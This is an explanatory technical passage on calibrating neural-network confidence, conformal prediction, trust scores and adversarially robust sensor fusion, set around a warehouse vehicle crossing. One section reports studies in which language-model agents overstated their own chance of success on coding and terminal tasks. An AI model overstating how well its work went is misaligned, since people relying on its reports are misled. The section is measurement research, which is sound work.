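Researchers therefore also measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A common measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and what happened. It reflects both calibration and this separation.

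Calibration of an object detector usually covers only the objects it reports. A box that the detector misses in dust has no score to check, so a detector can be well calibrated and still miss many boxes.

### Getting better uncertainty from a network

Temperature scaling, the simplest correction, divides every logit by a constant T before applying softmax. Engineers choose the T that minimises the average of −log(score of the correct answer) on labelled images kept out of training. For the logits 3.2 and 1.0, a T of 2.33 lowers the "box" score from 0.90 to 0.72, which matches the camera's record in clear air. The order of the answers does not change, so the network's classifications stay the same. Isotonic regression is a more flexible alternative that fits a non-decreasing curve from stated confidence to observed accuracy.

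Engineers can average the probabilities from an ensemble, which is a group of networks usually trained from different random starting points. If five networks give "box" probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.40 and 0.30, the mean is 0.68. The mean would be the same if every network gave 0.68, but the disagreement here suggests epistemic uncertainty, meaning that the training data did not settle how to classify this image. The networks may still agree on a mistake if they all learned from the same clear-air images. Five networks also need about five times as much computing as one.

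Dropout sampling gets a similar spread of answers from one network. Engineers run the same image through the network repeatedly, each time switching off a different random share of its neurons, the small units that make up the network. They then calculate the average and spread of the results. Ouattara and colleagues used 30 runs and switched off each neuron with a probability of 20%. The method avoids training several networks but still needs repeated runs on every image.

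In a single run, an evidential network outputs an amount of evidence for each possible answer. Adding 1 to each amount gives the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two answers. The uncertainty is the number of possible answers divided by the sum of those parameters. If a network outputs 7 units of evidence for "box" and 3 for "clear", its uncertainty is 2 ÷ 12, or 0.17. The subjective opinion based on ten dust trials had the same uncertainty, but the network's 7 and 3 come from a learned formula rather than from observed trials. Engineers have to test these outputs against real results, as with any other score.

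### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past errors to produce a range or a set of answers that contains the truth at a guaranteed average rate. Suppose engineers have checked 99 of the camera's distance estimates against tape measurements and want a 90% guarantee. They sort the 99 errors by size and use the 90th smallest as the bound. If that error is 20 centimetres and the camera next estimates that a box is 4.00 metres away, the vehicle uses a range of 3.80 to 4.20 metres.

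The guarantee follows from how the errors rank. If the new case comes from the same process as the old ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank among all 100 errors. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and so within the bound. For n past errors and a target rate of 1 − α, the bound is the past error at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The guarantee holds for any network, however badly calibrated, but a poor network will produce wide ranges.

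For classification, engineers can define the error as 1 minus the score of the correct answer. The method then returns the set of answers whose error would fall within the bound. For an ambiguous image, the set may contain both "box" and "clear", and a designer could have the system ask for help when this happens.

The 90% is an average over both new cases and the sets of past errors that engineers might have collected. A bound based on 99 past errors might cover 87% or 93% of future cases, depending on which errors were collected. The guarantee also doesn't apply to a particular object or type of object. Boxes block the crossing on only 5% of approaches, so a method that always returned "clear" would be right 95% of the time and miss every box. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports that the guarantee held on familiar images overall but not within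 individual classes, and that it failed when the researchers changed how common each class was.

Engineers can calculate a separate bound for approaches with a box if they have enough of those cases. With the ten dust trials, the bound for a 90% target would be the largest of the ten errors. A 95% target would require the 11th smallest error, so ten trials are too few.

New conditions also break the assumption behind the ranking argument. If the 99 measurements come from clear air, errors in dust may be larger than nearly all of them. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) reports some average coverage rates below one half in tests on foggy images. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested mixtures of 26 kinds of data, and standard conformal prediction missed its target on some mixtures. Three adapted methods and one designed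 for the worst case met the target on all of them, but the worst-case method covered far more cases than necessary, which generally means larger and less useful sets.

Some methods try to adjust the bound without labelled examples from the new conditions. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) uses the network's own guesses as provisional labels. This method reduced the loss of coverage on three standard image collections but made the prediction sets larger. Its theoretical guarantee depends on a limit on how far conditions have changed, and engineers would have to justify that limit for dust.

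### Calibration under distribution shift

Temperature scaling has the same weakness. At the crossing, dust makes the camera miss more boxes and raise more false alarms, so the share of "box" reports that are correct falls from 72% to 42%. A temperature that corrects the score from 90% to 72% in clear air would leave it 30 points too high in dust.

Ovadia and colleagues found in 2019 that temperature scaling worked well under familiar conditions but often failed under even moderate shifts away from them. Networks at that time were typically overconfident even before any shift. Some newer networks are underconfident instead, and shift affects them differently.

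*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compares three newer image classifiers with three older ones on the large ImageNet collection and 97 altered or newly collected versions of it, including 19 types of artificial damage at five levels of severity. ConvNeXt, one of the newer classifiers, was right on 86.2% of the ordinary images, but its confidence was too low, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.094. Temperature scaling reduced its ECE to 0.016.

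As the damage became more severe, the newer networks became less accurate but their ECE fell. Confidence tends to rise relative to accuracy under shift, so a network that starts out underconfident can become better calibrated. Suppose a network states 80% confidence and is right 90% of the time. If damage to the images lowers its accuracy to 80% while its confidence stays the same, its calibration error disappears. If its confidence had earlier been corrected to 90%, it would now be overconfident. Hekler and colleagues saw a similar reversal in a network called EVA, where temperature scaling raised the ECE by 0.018 at the fourth level of damage and 0.034 at the fifth.

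The newer networks lost their advantage on specialised images. When Hekler and colleagues retrained networks on skin-lesion images and then damaged the images, calibration error rose along with classification error, even in the newer designs. They attribute the earlier robustness to training on vast amounts of similar data. A warehouse that retrains a popular network on its own images therefore has to measure calibration again.

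Roschewitz and colleagues tested 420 models on eight tasks with real changes, such as new hospital scanners and photographs from new places. Ensembles of three models were better calibrated than single models, both in familiar conditions and under shift. For single models, adding a small number of unrelated pictures of textures to the data used for temperature scaling worked best, but it often made calibration worse in familiar conditions. It was a poor choice for ensembles, where correcting each member separately before averaging worked better.

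Lehmann and colleagues got less encouraging results when they tested 16 networks on satellite and aerial images with simulated cloud and other disturbances. Neither temperature scaling nor ensembles made up for the loss of calibration. A third method, based on Gaussian processes, roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images. The findings on ensembles may differ because the researchers built them differently. Roschewitz and colleagues combined separately trained models, whereas Lehmann and colleagues kept the main part of each network fixed, so all members of an ensemble received the same distorted description of a cloudy image.

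Lehmann and colleagues also tried letting the networks abstain when their confidence was low. At the highest level of cloud, average accuracy fell to 15%, but the networks were so confident that they almost never abstained. A vehicle that stops only when its camera reports low confidence would fail in the same way.

For road scenes, *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) compared the calibration of several object detectors in clear weather, rain, fog and snow, and at night. The YOLO detectors had low ECE in all of these conditions. Two other designs were poorly calibrated even in clear weather, and their calibration was worse in the other conditions.

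| Networks | ECE in familiar conditions | ECE after a shift |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN road detector | 0.20 | 0.28 in rain |
| DETR road detector | 0.44 | 0.58 at night |
| Networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images | 0.023 | 0.44 under simulated cloud |
| Networks pretrained on everyday photographs | 0.024 | 0.25 under simulated cloud |

The last two rows come from the part of Lehmann and colleagues' study in which every network received ordinary colour images. The two groups were almost equally well calibrated before the shift, so a test on clean images would not have shown which would do better under cloud.

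Even if a correction works in fog, it cannot restore information that the camera has lost. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that Kuzucu and colleagues used isotonic regression to improve a detector's calibration on foggy street scenes, but the fog still made the detector worse at locating objects. It also describes a detector by Oksuz and colleagues that erred mainly by missing objects on a different set of driving images. Neither method guarantees a maximum miss rate in new conditions, and at the crossing, missed objects are the errors that lead to collisions.

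### The stated confidence of language-model planners and agents

Some robots use a language model to turn an instruction, such as moving a pallet to another bay, into a series of steps. Software agents use language models similarly to write programs or operate a computer. The model can also generate a percentage chance of success as text, but this estimate need not match how often it has succeeded in the past. The best recent measurements of the accuracy of these estimates come from software tasks, which are easier to score than a robot's actions.

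Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 programming tasks. A separate agent using the same model estimated the chance of success before, during and after each attempt. This agent could read the code but not run the tests. Its estimates after the attempt were far too high and barely separated successes from failures.

| Model | Mean stated chance of success | Actual success rate | AUROC |
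|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The actual rates depend on the benchmark's tests, so the gaps would be smaller if those tests wrongly rejected some correct programs. Estimates made before the work began had slightly higher AUROC for all three models, although the agents had less information then. One explanation is that a plausible-looking solution makes the agent reviewing it more confident. With only 100 tasks, however, the individual differences in AUROC were not statistically significant. During the work, confidence fell on 97% of Claude's tasks and 71% of GPT's, but the drops did not help identify failures. Claude's average drop was larger on tasks that succeeded (46 points) than on those that failed (38 points), and the size of GPT's drop had no clear link to the outcome.

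The researchers also told the reviewing agent to look for bugs before giving an estimate. This lowered the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. GPT's estimates fell almost equally on successes and failures, so the instruction made it less confident without helping it recognise failures. A simple statistical correction to GPT's original estimates reduced the ECE to 0.01, but this kind of correction preserves their order, so they would still be poor at identifying failures. For Gemini and Claude, confidence fell more on failures, although these differences were not statistically significant either.

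More recent tests of other models also found overconfidence. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict, before acting, whether they would succeed at tasks in a command-line terminal. On the easier of two task sets, the predictions were too high by 13 points for GLM-5.2, a large model, and by 22 and 38 points for two much smaller ones. On the harder set, the gaps were 15, 24 and 41 points. All the models lowered their predictions for the harder tasks, but not by enough. Such overconfidence could matter for a robot that runs a small model on board and must decide when to consult a larger one.

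Training on actual outcomes can make an agent's confidence more accurate. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded an agent for confidence that matched its eventual success or failure in text-based simulations, including one of household tasks. The agent became better at recognising early which tasks it would fail, without becoming worse at the tasks. It did not become clearly better at telling which attempts at the same task would fail. A warehouse robot with the same limitation might recognise that some pallets are hard to lift, but not whether its current lift is going wrong.

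Another approach estimates confidence from a record of the agent's work instead of the percentage the agent states. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, extract features from the whole sequence of steps and use a simple model to estimate the chance of success. On eight benchmarks, they report better calibration and better separation of successes from failures than strong existing methods. None of this shows how well calibrated a planner's confidence would remain when its camera sends it false information.

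### Trust scores for the network itself

A network can be confident because it learned from bad data, and its softmax score does not show where that confidence came from. Two research systems, DeepTrust and PaTAS, are designed to give a network a separate trust score that accounts for its training data. Both calculate this score using subjective opinions.

*There Is Hope After All* (Cheng, Nazarian and Bogdan, 2020) introduced DeepTrust. Someone first supplies an opinion about the training data, such as full belief in sound data or full uncertainty about damaged data. DeepTrust then multiplies opinions where the network multiplies an input by a parameter, and averages opinions where the network adds. During training, it counts outputs close to the correct label as favourable evidence and the rest as unfavourable. It combines the results into one opinion about the network and converts this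 to a trust probability, which equals belief plus the product of uncertainty and the base rate.

The team tested it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by deliberately changing some of the training labels. They used two networks, one with a single hidden layer of 1,000 neurons between input and output, and one with two hidden layers of 500 neurons each.

| Damaged training data | Accuracy, one layer / two layers | Trust probability, one layer / two layers |
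|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.3% / 91.0% | 78.5% / 67.5% |
| 10% | 81.2% / 80.7% | 60.7% / 44.7% |
| 30% | 67.9% / 65.2% | 50.0% / 25.1% |
| 100% | 36.1% / 37.2% | 50.0% / 25.1% |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that accuracy and trust need not go together, and suggest using the trust probability to choose between networks with similar accuracy. The results do little to support this, because accuracy fell by almost half between 30% and 100% damage while the trust probability did not change. At those levels, the trust probability seems to depend on the number of layers and hardly at all on how damaged the data are. The experiment also gives only one trust probability for each network, so it does not show whether DeepTrust can identify individual wrong answers.

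The best-known example of DeepTrust concerns the 2016 US presidential election. Its developers trained a network on more than 7,000 state polls, and the network predicted a win for Hillary Clinton. DeepTrust gave that prediction a trust probability of only 0.21, but it used the actual election result to calculate that score, when the prediction was already known to be wrong. DeepTrust also does not detect bad data. Mingxi Cheng told Tech Briefs that it treats noise as known beforehand.

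PaTAS, by Ouattara and colleagues, extends the idea to individual predictions. It runs a matching calculation on opinions alongside each neuron. PaTAS weakens the opinion about each input according to its opinion about the parameter that multiplies it, then averages the results and passes the average to the next layer. It forms its opinion about each parameter from the corrections made during training. Small corrections count in the parameter's favour and large ones count against it, but both carry less weight if the training labels are doubtful.

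For the comparison with ordinary confidence, the team estimated opinions about the inputs from how closely each pixel matched the training images. They combined these with the opinions about the parameters into a trust factor, P, and calculated a final score of P × confidence + (1 − P) ÷ number of possible answers. For example, if a digit classifier with ten possible answers is 90% confident and P is 0.5, the final score is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50.

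PaTAS did not predict errors better than softmax confidence. On clean MNIST images, both had an AUROC of 0.979 for separating right answers from wrong ones, and after the same correction they were equally well calibrated. On images with added noise, softmax had an AUROC of 0.974, compared with 0.895 for PaTAS. The noise barely reduced the network's accuracy, so PaTAS was assigning lower trust scores to many answers that were still right.

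It did reveal a problem that ordinary confidence scores can miss. In another experiment, the team added a small patch to a third of the training images and swapped the labels of the patched sixes and nines. The trained network still classified 98.0% of clean threes and 97.6% of clean sixes correctly. PaTAS gave the threes a trust value of 0.884 and the sixes only 0.503, because the parameters used for sixes had been trained partly on false labels. But when PaTAS treated all the pixels as trustworthy, sixes with the patch also received 0.503, although the network classified only 1% of them correctly. The score indicated a problem with what the network had learned about sixes, but not which sixes it would misclassify.

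PaTAS can also check for corrupted training labels without any test images. When the researchers changed 10% of the labels, its trust value fell from 0.998 to 0.682, while accuracy on test images fell only from 97.9% to 94.7%. With 50% changed, the trust value was almost the same, at 0.681, but accuracy fell to 82.8%. By default, PaTAS therefore detects corrupted labels but does not measure how many there are. Counting the labels that contradicted the network's confident predictions gave a good estimate of the number, but this requires access to the training data.

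PaTAS detected noisy digits much better than softmax did, but the pixel check alone did better still. That check relies on images that line up, as centred digits do. On photographs of traffic signs, it performed little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.545. A moving vehicle's camera produces images more like the traffic signs, so the warehouse's engineers would need another way to form opinions about its images before PaTAS could warn of dust.

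## Combining sensors and reports that may be wrong or hostile

If a box leaves no trace in the camera's image, no score for the camera's network can reveal it, but another source might. The warehouse vehicle also has a radar and can receive messages from other vehicles. An extra source may expose a mistake, but it may also repeat the mistake, or someone may have tampered with it.

### Adding radar to the camera

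Software can apply Bayes' rule to two reports at once. If the sensors' errors are independent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't make a miss by the other more likely, it can multiply their miss rates. In dust the camera misses 30% of boxes and the radar misses 10%, so both miss the same box 3% of the time. A box is present and both sensors report "clear" on 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.0015 of approaches. The crossing is empty and both report "clear" on 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.812 of approaches. The chance of a box after two "clear" reports is therefore about 0.2%, compared with 1.6% after a "clear" report from the camera alone.

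However, the sensors' errors may not be independent. A flattened grey carton could be hard to see in the image and also return a weak radar echo. Suppose the radar misses 30% of the boxes that the camera misses, while its overall miss rate stays at 10%. The two sensors together then miss 9% of boxes, and the chance of a box after two "clear" reports is about 0.55%, three times as high as before.

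| Camera in dust | Radar | Chance of a box, independent misses | Chance of a box, shared misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Clear | 0.2% | 0.55% |
| Clear | Box | 13% | 10% |
| Box | Clear | 7.6% | 1.2% |
| Box | Box | 87% | 88% |

Both columns assume that the sensors' false alarms are independent. If only the radar reports a box, the report is probably a false alarm, because the crossing is usually empty. But the chance of a box is still 13%, about eight times the chance given the camera's report alone.

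Common-cause errors are errors that several sources make together because of a single cause, such as an outdated map, a failing power supply or a shelf that blocks the view. Extra sensors help only with errors they do not share. If a shelf hides 1% of boxes from any sensor mounted on a vehicle, the vehicle will miss at least 1% of boxes however many sensors it carries. Sensors that work on different physical principles tend to share fewer errors, which is one argument against driving with cameras alone.

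To find out how often two sensors fail together, engineers have to test them on the same boxes. The camera missed three boxes in its ten dust trials. If the radar had found all three, that would be only weak evidence that the sensors fail independently, because it would happen 73% of the time with independent misses and 34% of the time with the shared misses above. But even if the camera missed every box that the radar misses, the chance of a box being there after two "clear" reports would be only about 0.6%.

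### Testing whether a reading is plausible

A tracking filter keeps a running estimate of where an object is. It predicts the next reading, then moves its estimate part of the way from the prediction towards the actual reading. The gain is the fraction of that gap it covers. In the Kalman filter, the best-known kind, the gain is larger when the prediction is less certain relative to the sensor.

The filter can also check whether a reading is plausible before using it. Suppose it predicts a distance of 20 metres and the sensor measures 26. The gap between prediction and measurement normally has a standard deviation of 2 metres, which allows for errors in both. The squared normalised error is ((26 − 20) ÷ 2)² = 9. If the errors follow a normal distribution, 95% of genuine readings give a value below 3.84, so the filter rejects this one.

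The same limit also rejects one genuine reading in twenty, or one every two seconds from a sensor that takes ten readings a second. Some of these readings may be important. If a box falls in front of an object that the vehicle is tracking, the measured distance jumps, and the limit may reject the reading even though it is correct.

A false signal that drifts slowly can pass this test because earlier false readings have already moved the estimate behind each prediction. Suppose an attacker always supplies a reading 3 metres beyond the filter's latest prediction. The squared normalised error is only 2.25 each time, so the filter accepts every reading. With a gain of one half, its estimate moves 1.5 metres per reading and is 15 metres too far after ten. Someone who did this to a car's adaptive cruise control could make the car close in on the vehicle ahead. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with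 MATE* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) points out that an invented object can get through in the same way if it moves realistically.

Testing several readings together slows the attacker down. The ten squared errors above total 22.5, which exceeds the 95% limit of 18.3 for ten readings. A test of the average gap is stricter, because genuine gaps fall on both sides of zero and largely cancel out. An attacker could pass it over ten readings only by keeping the average gap below about 1.2 metres, which would still move the estimate by about 6 metres. Comparing the signal with a sensor outside the attacker's control would reveal the drift more directly.

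### How many false sensors an estimator can tolerate

If an attacker controls half or more of the sensors, no method can guarantee a correct estimate, as *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013) explains. Suppose four rangefinders measure the distance to a box. Two correctly report 20 metres, and an attacker makes the other two report 26. The readings would be the same if the box were 26 metres away and the attacker controlled the other pair.

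An honest majority of sensors is necessary, but not always sufficient, for recovering a system's true state. A system is observable if its sensor readings over time determine its state, such as its position and speed. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) gives the exact condition for linear systems without noise. An estimator can recover the true state despite any s false sensors if and only if the system stays observable after losing any 2s sensors.

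The number is 2s because two states could each fit the same readings if up to s sensors are false, and the false sensors could be different for each state. Removing every sensor that is false under either state removes at most 2s sensors, and the remaining readings fit both states. If those readings are enough to determine the state, the two states must be the same.

Suppose a vehicle has two position sensors and a wheel-speed sensor. If the position sensors disagree, the vehicle cannot always use its wheel speed to work out which is wrong, because speed alone does not give its location. It therefore cannot tolerate even one false sensor, although the other two would be correct. With three position sensors, it could tolerate one false sensor. With only a camera and a radar at the crossing, a disagreement shows that at least one of them is wrong but not which.

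Better control software does not avoid this problem. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (2012) shows that if a controller can stabilise a system using sensors under attack, an estimator can also recover the system's state. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (2019) proves that, in linear systems, identifying the false sensors requires the same condition as finding the state, so it is no easier.

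The guarantees also depend on assumptions about the attacker. *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025), for example, assumes that the attacker falsifies no more than a set number of sensors and never switches to different ones. Because real sensors are noisy, small false changes can be hard to distinguish from ordinary errors. *A Survey on Cyber-Resilience Approaches for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) describes an estimator that still works when the noise has a known limit and fewer than half of the measurements are false. Checking the condition can take a lot of computing. For 20 sensors, of which four may be false, there are 125,970 ways to choose the eight to remove.

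### Discounting and fusing reports

Reports from other machines often come with a stated confidence, but the receiver may not fully trust the sender. Subjective logic handles this by discounting the report. Suppose another vehicle sends the opinion (0.9, 0, 0.1) on the statement "the crossing is clear", where the numbers are belief, disbelief and uncertainty. The receiving vehicle's opinion on whether the sender is reliable is (0.7, 0.1, 0.2). The discounted opinion is:

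- belief: 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63
- disbelief: 0.7 × 0 = 0
- uncertainty: 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37

As with Shafer's friend Betty, distrust of the sender increases uncertainty rather than disbelief. The discount reduces the evidence by a larger proportion than it reduces the belief. With the usual prior weight of 2, the original report is equivalent to 18 favourable observations, but the discounted one is equivalent to only 3.4. If a third vehicle passed the message on and deserved the same trust, a second discount would reduce the belief to 0.44.

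A simpler rule uses a single trust number, T, in place of a full opinion about the sender. Wilkins, Cvijic and Faber, in *A multi-agent trust framework for fusing subjective opinions with imperfect understanding*, propose it for sharing warnings about satellite collisions. The rule multiplies belief and disbelief by T, and the new uncertainty should be 1 − T + uT, where u is the report's uncertainty. The printed formula has a minus sign before uT, which would make the three parts of the example sum to 0.86 instead of 1. With the sign corrected, T = 0.7 gives (0.63, 0, 0.37), as before.

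The result depends on how engineers choose T. If they use the expected value of the trust opinion, with a base rate of 0.5, T is 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.8 and the result is (0.72, 0, 0.28). This gives the sender some benefit of the doubt, so it suits a familiar vehicle better than one that might be hostile.

To fuse independent opinions, the software converts them to counts of observations, adds the counts and converts the total back to an opinion. Two reports of (0.63, 0, 0.37) together give about 6.8 favourable observations, or (0.77, 0, 0.23). But if the second vehicle repeated the first one's report, adding the counts would use the same evidence twice, so the software should average the opinions instead, which leaves the result at (0.63, 0, 0.37).

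Adding counts also lowers uncertainty even when sources contradict each other. Combining the discounted opinions (0.63, 0, 0.37) and (0, 0.63, 0.37) gives (0.39, 0.39, 0.23). Uncertainty falls from 0.37 to 0.23 because this measure depends only on how much evidence there is. Wang and Singh's alternative, which Wilkins and colleagues adopt, also accounts for conflict by measuring how far the Beta distribution departs from a flat one. Its uncertainty is 0.32 with eight favourable observations, but 0.59 with four favourable and four unfavourable. The usual formula gives 0.20 in both cases.

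### Zadeh's example

Dempster's rule, from Dempster-Shafer theory, can behave much more strangely when sources conflict. It multiplies the masses from two sources, discards every impossible combination, and scales up the remaining masses so that they sum to one.

Lotfi Zadeh illustrated a problem with Dempster's rule using two doctors who examine the same patient. One assigns 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour. The other assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. The only diagnosis they have in common is the tumour, with a product of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards the other 99.99% as conflict and scales the 0.0001 up to 1, which gives complete certainty in a diagnosis that both doctors considered very unlikely.

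Defenders of the rule blame the inputs. Each doctor gave the other's main diagnosis zero probability, so a tumour is the only diagnosis both allow. Bayes' rule gives the same answer if the doctors' evidence is independent and they start with equal probabilities for the three diagnoses. If each doctor had instead given the other's main diagnosis a probability of 0.001, the tumour's probability would be about 5%, and meningitis and concussion would each get about 48%.

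Another reply is to discount the doctors' opinions before combining them. If each doctor is 90% reliable, 10% of each doctor's mass goes to the set of all three diagnoses. Dempster's rule then gives about 0.47 each to meningitis and concussion, 0.01 to the tumour and 0.05 to the set of all three. This result is much more sensible, but someone has to estimate the doctors' reliability.

Ronald Yager changed the rule to assign the conflicting mass to the set of all possibilities, so the doctors' combined opinion gives almost no information about the diagnosis. Philippe Smets left the remaining mass as it was and treated the conflicting mass as a possible sign that the right answer was missing from the list.

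The defenders are right that the certainty comes from the zeros, but software can easily produce zeros by rounding small scores or leaving possibilities out. A vehicle that uses Dempster's rule should therefore record how much mass it discards. When that amount is close to 100%, it is more likely that a sensor is faulty, or that two sensors are looking at different objects, than that a confident answer neither source supported is correct.

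### Estimating trust from a source's record

Discounting requires a reliability figure for each source, which some methods estimate from how well the source's reports agree with those of other sources. MATE (Multi-Agent Trust Estimator) does this for vehicles and fixed sensors that watch the same road intersection and report the objects they detect to a central computer. The computer keeps one Beta distribution for each source and one for each reported object. The paper calls these distributions "trust", although they estimate trustworthiness, meaning how well the information fits physical laws and the true scene.

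MATE repeats these steps as new data arrive:

1. It adjusts the existing distributions to allow for changes since the last update, because an attack can begin at any time.
2. It uses each source's laser scan to work out which areas that source can see, so that it does not penalise a source for missing a hidden object.
3. It counts a report of an object in the object's favour, and counts a failure to report a visible object against it. Each count is weighted by the average trust in the source.
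4. It raises trust in sources that report trusted objects, and lowers it in sources that report distrusted objects or miss trusted ones.

Suppose a source with a trust of 0.5 reports a box, while two sources with a trust of 0.8 can see the area and report nothing. A flat starting distribution of Beta(1, 1) becomes Beta(1.5, 2.6), so average trust in the box is 0.37. MATE can also weight negative evidence more heavily, so that trust is harder to gain than to lose. A weight of 3 would reduce the average to 0.21. The computer flags objects with low trust and gives distrusted sources less influence over its position estimates.

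Hallyburton and Pajic tested MATE in a driving simulator, with four sources at each intersection. They measured errors in the combined picture with a score that penalises both wrong positions and the wrong number of objects. When one source reported stationary objects that did not exist, MATE removed 94% of the extra error caused by the attack. When two sources reported false objects that moved at random, it reduced the error by an average of 76%. In a third test, one source hid two real objects. This hardly affected the combined picture because other sources detected them, but MATE still identified the source as untrustworthy.

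The same researchers adapted the method for drones that have no central computer. In *Trust-Based Assured Sensor Fusion in Distributed Aerial Autonomy* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025), each drone estimates trust in its neighbours by comparing their reports with its own combined picture. The method is based on a hidden Markov model, which treats trust as something that changes over time and that software can only infer from indirect evidence.

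The same report can reach a drone by several routes, so the method combines position estimates with covariance intersection, which averages them without assuming they are independent. If two estimates each have a variance of 4, treating them as independent would reduce the combined variance to 2. Covariance intersection leaves it at 4, because both estimates may come from the same reading. The method then weights each estimate by trust. If three drones with trusts of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 report distances of 20, 20 and 26 metres with equal precision, the result is 20.6 metres, compared with 22 for a plain average, so the distrusted drone still moves the estimate, but by less.

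In a simulation with 25 drones, some began reporting false objects after 1.5 seconds. The share of reported objects that were real fell at first, then returned almost to its earlier level as the drones learned which neighbours to distrust. The trust estimates were close to 80% accurate. In further tests with 10 to 50 drones and attacks on up to half of them, accuracy improved as the network became denser and fell as the share of attacked drones rose. The method could not detect a false object in an area that only one drone could see.

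Saidi, Schmickler and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Trustworthiness for Good Decision Making in Autonomous Systems*, rank sources by sensor quality instead of by past agreement. In one example, they rank five vehicles viewing a pedestrian crossing by how much of the crossing each can see and how large the pedestrian appears in its image. Under the two-expert rule, a vehicle changes its answer only if two better-placed vehicles both disagree with it. Three of the vehicles detect the pedestrian, and the rule corrects the other two.

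They also simulated 20 systems in up to 100 random configurations. Before the systems shared information, 52.7% of their answers were wrong.

| Rule | Errors corrected | Errors introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the best source | 50.4% | 3% |
| Follow two better sources if they agree | 50.8% | 2% |
| Follow the majority | 8% | 50% |

The majority did badly mainly because the average source was wrong more than half the time. The majority of three independent sources is right only about 43% of the time when each source is right 45% of the time, but about 97% of the time when each is right 90% of the time. In a group of good sources, the majority rule did better than the two-expert rule.

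The simulation also assumed that higher-ranked sources make fewer errors, which favours any rule that follows those sources. At the crossing, a ranking made in clear air would put the camera above the radar, although the radar probably finds more boxes in dust.

### Honest majorities and trusted references

None of these methods avoids the limits on estimation under attack. MATE coped with attacks on half of its sources, but those sources reported false objects that moved at random, so they would rarely have supported each other. If two colluding sources reported the same false box and two equally trusted honest ones did not, the evidence would be tied. Giving negative evidence extra weight would then correctly lower trust in the false box. But it would also lower trust in a real box that the colluding sources had agreed to hide, and at the crossing, hiding a real box is more dangerous than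 inventing a false one.

The methods can break such ties if some sources are known in advance to deserve more trust. A fixed sensor with a trust of 0.95 would outweigh two unfamiliar vehicles with a trust of 0.4 each. Hallyburton and Pajic propose using this prior trust when there is no honest majority, but they warn that wrong starting values can seriously weaken fault detection, particularly when there are few drones. An attacker who took over the trusted sensor would also gain its extra influence. MATE's central computer must be trustworthy too, because it receives all the reports and calculates the trust in every source.

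The two-expert rule needs no honest majority, but an attacker needs to control only the two highest-ranked sources. If those two agree, everyone below them eventually adopts their answer. Saidi and colleagues suggest that their approach might work when more than a third of reports are wrong. They compare this with Leslie Lamport's work on how machines can reach agreement when some of them send false messages. In the basic version of that problem, agreement requires more than two-thirds of the machines to work correctly. The comparison is weak because the errors in Saidi's simulation were random, while the faulty machines in Lamport's problem can send whatever messages do the most damage.

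Counting sources is also risky if anyone can add new ones. Song and Barber (2026) note in *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* that reputation systems are vulnerable to collusion and to Sybil attacks, in which one attacker creates many identities. A warehouse can reduce this risk by accepting messages only from registered vehicles, but registration doesn't help if someone takes over one of them.

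The warehouse could also test its sources by placing a box at the crossing at known times and recording which sources report it. This would check each source against what is actually on the floor instead of against the other sources, so it could reveal an error that they all share. The staff would have to vary the times, because an attacker who knew the schedule could send accurate reports during the tests and false ones afterwards.

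## Deciding whether to act, check, ask or stop

After the camera reports "clear" in dust, the warehouse vehicle's software estimates the chance of a box at about 1.6%. Whether that is low enough to cross depends on how bad a collision would be compared with stopping. The vehicle may also be able to delay the choice to take another reading or ask a person.

### The stopping threshold

If p is the chance that there is a box, crossing has an expected loss of 50p, because a collision loses 50 units and a safe crossing loses nothing. Stopping loses 1 unit whether or not there is a box. The vehicle should therefore stop when 50p is greater than 1, which means when p is above 2%.

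At a 1.6% chance of collision, crossing has an expected loss of about 0.82 units, slightly less than the 1 unit lost by stopping. In clear air, the expected loss from crossing is only about 0.05 units. The vehicle should stop when the chance of a collision exceeds the loss from a stop divided by the loss from a collision, so the threshold depends on someone's judgement of both losses. If a collision were rated at 100 units, the threshold would be 1%, and the same vehicle with the same camera should stop at a 1.6% risk.

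### When the evidence does not settle the choice

The ten dust trials gave a range of 0.4% to 3.5% for the chance of a box, so the expected loss from crossing is between 0.2 and 1.75 units. The loss from stopping is 1 unit, which lies inside that range. Crossing is the better choice only if the camera finds more than about 63% of boxes in dust. Ten trials are too few to show that it does, but if the camera found 700 boxes in 1,000 trials, the vehicle could cross.

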